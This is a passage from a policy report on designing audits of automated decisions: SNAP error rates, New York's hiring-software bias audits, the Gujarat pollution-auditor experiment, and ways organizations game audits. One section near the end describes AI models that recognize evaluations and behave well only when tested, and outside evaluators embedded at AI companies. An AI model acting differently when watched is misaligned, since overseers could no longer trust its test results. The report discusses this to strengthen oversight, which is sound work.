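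Wisconsin, which used the same consultant, admitted to asking leading questions and to discouraging households from cooperating, which gave it grounds to drop their cases. It also omitted verifying information from the documents it gave USDA, according to the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*. Federal re-checks offer little protection against this if the second reviewer relies on the first reviewer's file.

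By July 2021, seven state agencies and the consultant had settled, and the federal government had recovered over $60 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Department of Children and Families Agrees to Pay $17.5 Million*. The claims resolved by Florida's settlement were only allegations, with no determination of liability.

USDA suspended its annual error-rate reports after identifying problems in 2014. The official error rate for that year was 3.66%, about a third of the 2025 rate, but many states were understating their errors at the time, so we can't tell from these figures how much accuracy has changed. A federal regulation now requires states that want federal money towards a quality-control contractor to notify the department at least 30 days before hiring one.

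### Charging states for their error rates

A 2025 law requires states with error rates of 6% or more to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027. Their share is 5% if the rate is below 8%, 10% if it is between 8% and 10%, and 15% if it is higher. AEI's *SNAP’s New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool* estimates that states could owe up to $11 billion a year unless they lower their error rates. The case for charging them is that they decide who gets benefits but have not had to pay for them.

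The samples are too small for such narrow steps. Bauer and Schanzenbach report an average standard error of about 1.1 points for a state's annual rate, so a typical 95% confidence interval is more than four points wide, while the middle steps are two points wide. Illinois's estimated rate in 2023 was 9.91%. If officials had drawn a new sample from the same caseload, the state would have had about a 51% chance of falling in the 10% step and a 46% chance of falling in the 15% step.

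SNAP's older penalties, which remain in force, allow for this uncertainty, but the new charge uses the estimate alone. USDA can impose the older penalties only if the lower end of the confidence interval for a state's error rate exceeds 105% of the national rate for two years in a row.

Bauer and Schanzenbach conclude that even a state that works hard to reduce errors can't count on a lower rate, and they want Congress to repeal the charge. They are right about small changes near a threshold, but samples can reveal a large improvement. Hawaii's rate fell from 20.94% in 2023 to 6.68% in 2024, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Chance would be unlikely to explain a 14-point drop even if both figures had a standard error of 3.9 points, as Alaska's did.

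The law also creates a perverse incentive, because it delays the charge for states with error rates of at least 13.33%. Hawaii succeeded in lowering its rate, but it could have avoided more than $30 million in potential costs by leaving the rate high. The same rule made California's position in 2023 especially uncertain. Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that California had roughly even chances of owing nothing and of owing 15% of its benefits, or more than $2 billion.

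On December 3, 2026, governors and local governments asked Congress to delay the charge (National Governors Association, *NGA Letter on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties*, 2026). Three days later, leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a bill that would postpone it until fiscal year 2030 (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). Congress has not yet passed the bill.

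A delay would give states time to improve, but it would not make the measurements more precise. Averaging three years of results would cut the typical standard error from 1.1 points to about 0.6. Congress could also replace the steps with a charge that rises gradually, so that a difference of a tenth of a point could no longer cost a state an extra 5% of its benefits.

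## What New York City's hiring law shows about writing an audit requirement

SNAP's error rates come from a mandated audit, and the federal rules for it settle details as small as how a state draws its sample and how large a wrong payment must be to count. A legislature that wants auditors to examine companies' automated decisions has similar choices to make:

- Which systems does the law cover, and who decides whether a system is one of them?
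- Who carries out the audit?
- What does the auditor measure?
- Whose data does the auditor use?
- How often does a system need a new audit?
- What must the company publish, and where?
- Who enforces the law?
- What must the company do if the result is bad?

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision software. Employers that use such software to screen people for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor every year to compare its outcomes for men and women and for different racial and ethnic groups. They must also post a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the software.

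### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021), covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment. Under DCWP's much narrower rules, software meets that test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

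An employer that weights a software score and an interview equally can therefore argue that the law does not apply, because the score does not outweigh the interview. The employer in the earlier example, where a score with a 20% weight decided who got the job, can make the same argument. Under Colorado's rules, that employer would have to rebut a presumption that the score influenced the decision. In New York, two employers can use identical software and have different duties, and an applicant cannot see the weights.

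For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study explains that these counts can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted report may not use automated hiring software, or may have decided that the law does not cover it. It may have done an audit and kept the results private because of the legal risk, or posted them where the students did not look. It may also have sent its notices by email, which the law permits.

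The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell whether the others are violating the law. The students found reports from 18 of the 391 employers, which is under 5% of covered employers if the law applied to all 391 and 100% if it applied only to those 18.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in a larger search, *Auditing the Audits*. They looked for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may only store applications, so these figures don't show how many companies should have published an audit.

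Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they start using a covered tool. This would make audits easier to find, but employers that consider themselves exempt would still not register. A legislature could address this by requiring any employer that uses scores or rankings without an audit to file a short statement explaining why it is exempt. The regulator could then check a random sample of these statements.

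### The impact ratio

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 women and 90 of 300 men for interviews. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

Under a long-standing federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. To reach 0.8 in this example, the tool would have to select 48 women instead of 40. The guideline is only a rule of thumb, and a ratio of 0.67 does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

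The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. A tool that selects 2 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men has the same ratio of 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. With 500 applicants, a gap as large as the one in the first example would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike, but with 20 applicants it would be common. Readers therefore need the number of applicants as well as the ratio. New York lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants with no figure.

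Many tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, and compares those shares. But employers choose their own cut-offs, and few would interview half of all applicants. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and they include 60 women and 140 men, the rates are 6% and 14% and the ratio is 0.43. A New York audit based on the median would not reveal this gap. An auditor could easily calculate the ratio at the employer's cut-off as well.

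Even a correctly calculated ratio does not show whether the software chooses suitable people, because a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large sample. The required categories also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying influenced this choice.

At a benefits agency, the impact ratio would be harder to interpret, because some groups may qualify more often than others. If the example agency approves 80% of claims from one group and 60% from another, the second group's ratio is 0.75, even if every decision is right. The agency's auditor should instead compare how often the software refuses people in each group who qualify. This requires reviewers to decide a sample of cases for themselves, which a New York auditor does not have to do.

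### How pooled data can hide a problem

New York lets auditors combine records from several employers that use the same tool. This helps employers with too few applicants for a useful audit of their own, but it can also hide what one of them is doing:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50, for women |
| Employer B | 180 of 300 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.92, for men |
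| Both together | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 130 of 300 (43.3%) | 0.91, for men |

At Employer A, a woman's chance of selection is half a man's. Yet the pooled figures show the tool selecting women slightly more often than men, because Employer B supplies 500 of the 700 applicants. Employer A could post the pooled result, and applicants would see no sign of a problem. The auditor could prevent this by also publishing each employer's figures, with margins of error for employers with few applicants.

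Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits in 44 reports, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the report. They found identical results in reports from different employers. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, had probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a hiring software company. The law allows an audit to pool data from several employers, which may explain the duplicates, but this was not clear from the reports.

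New York auditors may use test data if there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used records of real applicants, and the rest were unclear. One auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group similar results, regardless of how the tool treats real people. A law that allows test data should at least require the auditor to run the actual tool on realistic applications.

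Many applicants also do not state their race or sex. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Suppose that in the first example, another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 300 women, or 13%. If they were all women and it selected them all, it selected 140 of 300, or 47%. With the men's rate held at 30%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56.

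Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

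An employer can narrow the range without asking applicants for more information, because it knows how many of those 100 people the tool selected. If it selected 25, the women's ratio must lie between 0.48 and 0.96, by the same method. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish selection rates for applicants with missing information, which New York does not require.

### What the published audits contain

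In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8, but the two findings are compatible. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the earlier study's 386 ratios, which came from 13 distinct reports, exceeded 0.8. The other 4% is about 15 ratios, an average of more than one per report.

The more groups an audit compares, the more likely it is to find a low ratio, and some low ratios will be due to chance. The 53% is therefore a poor guide to how many tools discriminate. All the low ratios in the later study involved race, either alone or combined with sex. When the researchers looked at each type of comparison separately, 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio showed a non-White group whose rate was less than four-fifths of the White applicants' rate. The others had no clear pattern.

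The employers that published audits may also differ from those that did not. An employer with a very low impact ratio has more reason to keep the audit private or to decide that the law does not cover its software.

Auditors interpreted the rule for calculating the ratio differently, particularly on which groups could serve as the comparison. More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group rate. A worked example in the rules that included a very small group would probably have prevented most of these differences.

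The reports were also hard to find. New York has no public register, and employers post summaries on their own websites in whatever format they like. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the reports and extracting their data. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could verify it. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs employers used the tool for.

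Requiring an audit every year did not ensure new evidence every year either. The researchers found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 updates for only 13 of them, and some of the updates seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. To make audits comparable from year to year, they recommend that employers submit them to a public archive in a standard format, with the tool's version number and the dates of the data.

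Some companies claimed more than their audits could support. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. The law requires auditors to be independent, but employers choose them, which can affect what the auditors are willing to report.

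### The law sets no minimum ratio

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law and can keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and Local Law 144 expressly preserves applicants' right to sue and the powers of the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The law relies mainly on publicity. According to *Null Compliance*, the idea is that applicants can avoid unfair tools, which gives employers and software companies a reason to improve them. Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a covered tool. Applicants can then ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Someone who needs a job may not be able to turn down an employer whose published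 audit results look unfair.

Having to publish audit results also gives employers a reason to publish nothing. Fines reach $1,500 a day for a repeated violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law does not make clear whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.5 would help the plaintiffs. An employer that expects a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to risk the fine. The study does not show how many employers have reasoned this way, but lawmakers should expect some to.

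One solution is to protect employers from some legal claims if they publish a poor result and correct the problem, but people the tool had already rejected unfairly might lose compensation. Another is to ban tools with a ratio below 0.8, but small employers would cross that line by chance, just as states can cross the steps in the SNAP charge by chance.

A better rule would make a low ratio trigger further work. The employer would have to find out which part of the process caused the gap, check whether another method could select equally good candidates with a smaller gap, and publish what it changed. The regulator could order the employer to stop using the tool if it did not do this or if the gap persisted. Bad results would then have consequences, but a low ratio would not automatically count as proof of discrimination.

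### A regulator that waited for complaints

DCWP was not well prepared to enforce the law. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. She said it took an "education-first" approach and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

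The New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement and published the results in December 2025. Auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Many applicants would also have had no reason to complain, because they don't know about the software if an employer illegally fails to notify them.

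DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews, or consulted the city's technology office.

The review is weak evidence of how many employers violate the law overall. Its 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the Comptroller found these problems among employers that were at least publicly trying to comply. The lists left out employers that should have published an audit but did not.

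*Null Compliance* blamed the weak enforcement partly on the law itself, which it said gave DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller disagreed, concluding that the agency could look for violations without a complaint but rarely did. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations by other means. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread violations.

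That last argument is weak, because an agency that mostly waits for complaints would have little such evidence even if violations were common. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports Gerchick and colleagues collected and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement. But Timko and Schmidt's summary of the Comptroller's main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

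Since then, DCWP has gained more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and it has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale, a law firm, advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

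Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (April 2026) describes the new leadership's first cases: a lawsuit over delivery workers' wages, a settlement of more than $5 million with delivery platforms, and actions against employment agencies that charged illegal fees. It mentions no case under Local Law 144.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. In May, council member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within DCWP that would receive complaints about these systems (Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026)). In an autumn speech, Levine emphasized enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

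More staff would help DCWP check published audits and follow up complaints, but it also needs to find out which employers the law covers. If it could require 300 randomly chosen employers to disclose what hiring software they use and how they weigh its output, it could estimate the share using covered tools to within about six percentage points. It could then check how many of those employers had a valid audit, and so report an actual compliance rate instead of null compliance. DCWP could also reconsider the test for "substantially assist", because the three conditions that let many employers exclude themselves come from its own rules. Setting a minimum ratio or requiring employers to respond to a bad result would probably need a new law.

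### Audits of online platforms and AI developers

Other audit laws are written differently. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates the companies covered, rather than leaving them to decide for themselves. Each must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service creates and handling users' complaints properly.

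The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out, or why it will not and what it will do instead. New York employers have no such duty, even if their published ratio is very low.

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models. It is the first US state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

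| | Local Law 144 | Article 37 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use covered hiring software | Very large online platforms and search engines | Large developers of advanced AI models |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity | Whether the company meets its duties under the Act | The developer, not individual decisions |
| How often | Within the year before use | At least once a year | Once a year, from 2028 |

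An Article 37 audit can address individual decisions indirectly. The Act forbids platforms from relying on automation alone to settle users' complaints about removed posts or suspended accounts, so an auditor has to examine whether qualified staff supervise this work. But a platform can have the required staff and procedures and still get many complaints wrong, and auditing a sample of its decisions would show how many.

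The Illinois audits are further removed from the people affected. An employer that uses a developer's model to rank applicants writes the instructions, supplies the applications and chooses the cut-off. Any of these could cause unfair rejections even if the developer's practices were sound. Similarly, the example agency could buy a model from a developer with an excellent audit and still miscalculate the income of everyone paid every four weeks.

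## Keeping mandated auditors independent and audits hard to game

Employers in New York choose and pay the auditors who examine their hiring software. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports bad results may lose the client, and one known for leniency may attract more clients. The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

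Since 1996, a court order has required many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

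Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the auditors' incentives at a random half of 473 factories. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
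- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these factories without warning the auditors.

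Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from their boilers. The back-checks showed that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the drop.

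The factories with the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from about 57% to 60%, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Factories just above the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

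Part of the difference in pollution comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They give good reasons to believe those readings were genuine, but the evidence that auditors became more honest is still stronger than the evidence for how much cleaner the factories became.

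Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher fees would achieve little if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would achieve less if factories could still hire the most lenient auditor.

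The new system did not lead more factories to file an audit. In the first year, more than a quarter of the factories in each group filed nothing. Auditor independence doesn't help when a company avoids the audit altogether, as many New York employers may have done.

### How likely an audit has to be

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested how the chance of a government audit affected corruption in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Olken measured missing money by comparing engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent. Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing money by eight percentage points. In an earlier version of the study, Olken (2005) reports that officials announced the higher chance in advance and that the savings justified the cost of the audits.

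Encouraging villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing spending on materials. One likely reason is that workers know when their pay is short, but few people can tell how much gravel should lie under a road. Benefit claimants likewise have difficulty detecting a faulty rule.

A simple calculation shows why the chance of an audit matters so much. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if:

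chance of an audit × chance that the audit finds the fault × penalty > gain from leaving the fault alone

Suppose a company saves $100,000 by not fixing its software, and an audit would find the fault half the time. If the chance of an audit is 4%, the penalty has to exceed $5 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. If an audit is certain, a penalty of just over $200,000 is enough.

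Back-checks on auditors can be less frequent because each auditor does many audits. If a regulator repeats a random 20% of audits, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of escaping every check. A legislature can therefore make false reports risky for about a fifth of the cost of repeating every audit.

### What carries over to software

Random assignment, central payment and back-checks would all work for audits of automated decisions. A regulator could collect a fee from every organization that has a covered system and pay the auditors from it. An auditor may need weeks to understand a complicated system, so the regulator should probably assign the same auditor for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest multi-year assignments for financial audits, where a new auditor first has to learn the client's books.

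Checking the auditor's accuracy is harder. Two people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but an error rate depends on judgments about individual cases, and honest reviewers can disagree about whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse. Some software audits avoid this problem. For example, anyone with the records can recalculate an impact ratio and should get exactly the same answer.

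Suppose an auditor samples 3,012 of the example agency's decisions and reports 30 errors, or 1%. A second auditor reviews a random 600 of the same cases, in which the first found six errors. The second finds those six and six more. If honest disagreements were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all six disagreements would favour the agency is 0.5^6, or less than 2%. The first auditor may have been biased or careless, and the regulator should want to know about either. If the same auditor favours every client while other auditors do not, the regulator has good reason to investigate.

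A second auditor can examine exactly the same automated decision as the first auditor did if the agency has kept the file and the version of the software that produced it. The agency must keep both, because a programmer can change the software overnight. Chimney emissions are harder to recheck, because the smoke from the day of the audit has gone by the time the second auditor arrives.

If a law set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 and a great many audits reported 0.81, the regulator should look closely at them, because that cluster would be as suspicious as the one just below the pollution limit.

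### What an auditor can find with each kind of access

An independent auditor can still miss a fault if the organization provides too little information.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs, such as totals and refusal rates | Large differences between groups, and sudden changes | Faults in small groups, and whether any particular decision was right |
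| Test queries, in which the auditor submits invented cases | Rules that treat similar cases differently | How many real people a fault affects, and bad data in their files |
| Decision logs | How common an error is, whom it affects, and how long staff spent on each case | Facts that nobody recorded, and decisions missing from the log |
| The model and its training data | Skewed training examples, and factors that stand in for race or disability | What staff do with the output, and whether this is the version in use |

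The example agency's rule for four-weekly pay shows how these kinds of access work together. Its effect is too small to see in the published totals, because people paid every four weeks make only 1% of claims. An auditor can expose it with two test queries, using invented claimants who each earn $24,000 a year. One receives $2,000 a month and the other $1,846 every four weeks. In a month with two paydays, the software counts the second claimant's income as $3,692 and cuts the benefit. But the auditor has to think of testing pay frequency, and the queries don't show how many real claimants lost money.

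An auditor can get that number from the decision log. The log can also help the auditor choose which tests to run, for example if it shows that four-weekly claimants appeal unusually often. An auditor with access to the program could read the rule directly. If the software had instead learned from past decisions, the auditor would need its training data to check whether those decisions already contained the mistake.

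Even complete access to the software would not have exposed some of the real faults. An auditor could have learned that British parents had come home across the Irish border only by asking the families, and could have found the Australian fault only by comparing the software with the law.

An auditor also has to check that a log is complete. If the example agency made 1,000,000 decisions but its log contains only 985,000, and 1% of those are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from just under 1% to almost 2.5%, depending on how many of the missing 15,000 were wrong. The auditor can compare the log with records that someone else keeps, such as the bank's list of payments.

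For most systems that decide individual cases, a law should guarantee auditors at least the right to run test queries and read decision logs. With both, auditors can find what is wrong and how many people it affects, without a software company having to hand over its model.

### Why a system can look better in an audit than in use

The simplest reason is that the organization knows when the audit will happen. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a factory could run its filters on the day of the visit and switch them off afterwards. Similarly, a benefits agency could put its best staff on the cases it expects an auditor to see.

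A system can also behave differently when it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model can do this without anyone intending it, and if it behaves well only when it recognizes a test, it will look safer than it is. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, as one reason that testing a finished model is not enough.

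Sometimes the audited organization chooses the evidence, as when state officials made their SNAP error rates look better by dropping difficult cases from the sample. Invented test cases can also mislead, even when everyone is honest, because they tend to be neater than real claims, with no missing pages or contradictory dates.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) mathematically model a company that deliberately changes its answers to the regulator but not to anyone else. They show that the company can easily fool an auditor who judges the answers against a public dataset. An auditor does better with knowledge of the right answers that the company lacks, but can still miss some unfairness.

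Auditors therefore want to choose their own cases after the system has made its decisions. An announced one-week audit covers about 2% of the year, while a random sample from the past year's log draws on the whole year, and the agency can't prepare for it because the decisions have already taken effect. To make later editing detectable, the agency can send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records.

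The auditor can then compare the system's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. For example, the auditor can resubmit the facts from 1,000 logged decisions as test queries, using the same version of the software. If 30 answers differ, the agency has to explain why. Some AI models give varying answers to identical questions, so the auditor should first submit a set of cases twice to see how much variation is normal. Auditors can also use ordinary customer accounts, as the shoppers who uncovered Instacart's price tests did, so that the company can't tell their queries from anyone else's.

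### Can audits become a ritual?

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often become rituals that reassure the public but teach it little. Auditors check whether an organization has a system of controls because this is easier than checking the quality of its work, and the organization then puts its effort into looking auditable.

Gujarat's old system fits this description. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, so it gave most of them only a token review. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them. Factories kept paying for the reports even though hardly anyone believed them.

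A worthless audit can also do harm. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), warn that audits without clear standards can give false assurance about harmful or illegal systems. The New York auditor who "passed" tools despite missing demographic data gave this kind of assurance. An agency with a certificate may find it easier to dismiss complaints, much as Green fears that promising human review helps governments defend bad software.

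Defenders of audits reply that most of these failures have known remedies. Professional standards would specify what every auditor must test. Auditors would be liable for negligent or dishonest reports. A public register would let outsiders find missing audits and compare auditors. Financial auditing already has some of these remedies. Since 2002, a nonprofit oversight body in the United States has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and fined them.

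The Gujarat results support both sides. They show that audits that told regulators little can become informative within two years, at an estimated cost of about $1,300 per factory, according to Duflo and colleagues. But Gujarat already had standards for auditors and the power to disqualify them, and these did not prevent widespread false reporting. A penalty for false reports deters nobody if the regulator never checks the readings. A legislature that can afford only some of these remedies should therefore start with assigned auditors and back-checks. It should add standards next, because without them it is hard to prove that a software auditor was negligent. These remedies don't help if the audit measures the wrong thing or nobody acts on the result.

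### What outside evaluators of AI companies may publish

Some AI developers have recently let outside evaluators into their offices, and the terms show that the right to publish can matter a great deal. GovAI, a research organization, argues in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators need access to a company's staff and internal systems because the risks depend partly on how the company uses its own models. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months.

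In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove evidence from their reports. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on removed material. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

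OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people working inside the company for four months. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

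Under both sets of terms, the company can keep evidence from the public, but the evaluator can disclose that the company has done so. This is much better than a silent omission, but it still leaves the company with a great deal of control. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR acknowledges. Another problem is that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The central pool in Gujarat worked on the same principle as pooled funding.

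A law can reduce the conflict between disclosure and secrecy by giving the regulator the full report in confidence and requiring the public version to show where anything was removed. Organizations that make automated decisions about people also have less need for secrecy than AI developers do. Publishing an agency's error rate, or the number of claimants whose income it miscalculated, would not help a competitor build a better model.

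## Deciding who must be told what

A claimant whose benefit has just stopped needs to know why it stopped and how to challenge the decision. The agency's error rate is of little use to the claimant, but a regulator needs it to choose which agency to examine, and would learn little from individual explanations. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify who receives the information as well as what it contains.

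| Audience | What they can do with information | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | Correct a fact, ask for a review, appeal | Sees only one case |
| A professional adviser or a rival firm | An adviser can recognize a fault that several clients share, and a rival can offer customers a better deal | Advisers meet only people who seek help, and rivals can't help people who have no choice of provider |
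| The regulator | Demand confidential records, compare organizations, impose penalties | Has time to examine only a few organizations closely |
| Researchers | Find patterns in large datasets and publish them | Can't force an organization to change |

Suppose again that the example agency's rule for four-weekly pay causes 200 wrong decisions a year. A welfare charity that advises one claimant in twenty would see about ten of them, enough for an alert adviser to notice that all ten claimants get their wages every four weeks. The charity could then tell the regulator, which can order the agency to search its records for the other 190.

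### Whether people read notices

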